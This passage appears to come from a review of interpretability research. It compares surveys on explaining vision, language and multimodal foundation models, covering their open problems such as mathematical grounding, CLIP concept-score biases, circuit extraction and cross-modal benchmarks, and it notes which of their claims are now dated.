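Surveys of vision, language and multimodal models ask different questions, but they all report weaknesses in evaluation.

| Survey | Focus | Problems it lists as open |
|---|---|---|
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Foundation models as tools for explaining vision models | Mathematical grounding, new kinds of data, quantitative evaluation, biases of the explaining model |
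| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | Mostly language models: influential inputs, stored knowledge and training examples | Conflicting measures of faithfulness, how models store and retrieve knowledge, explanations that work across kinds of data |
| Lin and colleagues | Which methods for language models carry over to models that handle images | Circuits, abstract concepts, tracing outputs to training data, long answers about images |

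Kazmierczak and colleagues call an explanation mathematically grounded if it can be derived from stated principles. Shapley values meet this definition, unlike a sentence from a captioning model. They suggest describing an encoder's representations with simple probability distributions, so that at least everything after the encoder is mathematically explainable. These distributions would still need to be checked on unusual images, where they tend to fit worst.

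New kinds of data such as sound and depth raise a more practical problem, because they have no datasets as large and varied as those for images and text. It is also harder to get concept labels from a pretrained model where no equivalent of CLIP has been trained on enough examples.

The fourth problem Kazmierczak and colleagues list is whether CLIP's concept scores correspond to patterns in the image or to associations CLIP learned in pretraining. This problem is specific to using one foundation model to explain another. Random-concept baselines address only part of it, because they can't detect a score that is informative but labeled with the wrong concept.

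Lin and colleagues conclude that the main techniques for explaining language models also work on multimodal models with moderate changes, but that the results can differ. In language models, experiments traced factual recall to the middle layers. In image generators, similar experiments showed that concepts such as artistic style were spread across the layers of the network that removes noise, though they could be localised in the text encoder. A finding about where one type of model stores knowledge is therefore only a hypothesis about other types.

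They also point out that descriptions of CLIP's internal parts mostly concern simple concepts such as colour and location. It is unclear whether the same methods could find something as abstract as a physical law. As of 2025, researchers could identify individual components of multimodal models that matter for a task, but extracting the whole connected circuit remained an open problem.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* calls for standard benchmarks to compare explanations across text and images. This is difficult partly because the same method can have different weaknesses in each. Integrated gradients, for instance, applies to both pixels and words, but a black image and an empty sentence are very different baselines.

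Several of the surveys' remarks are out of date. Kazmierczak and colleagues, who covered papers up to January 2025, reported that models answering questions about images, such as BLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4, had serious difficulty with puzzles and mathematics unless prompted to reason step by step. The best models of late 2026 solve mathematical problems far harder than those in the benchmarks, and many models now learn to reason before answering, so they need no special prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, which covers work up to May 2025, states that the explanation of language models with image input is underexplored. Studies using planted hints or sparse autoencoders have since begun to address this.

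The warnings about bias are less dated. Kazmierczak and colleagues listed stereotypes and accidental correlations among the faults of CLIP and of models that answer questions about images. The specific error rates come from old models and need to be measured again, but newer models still have the underlying problem, as the hospital signatures in recent pathology encoders show.
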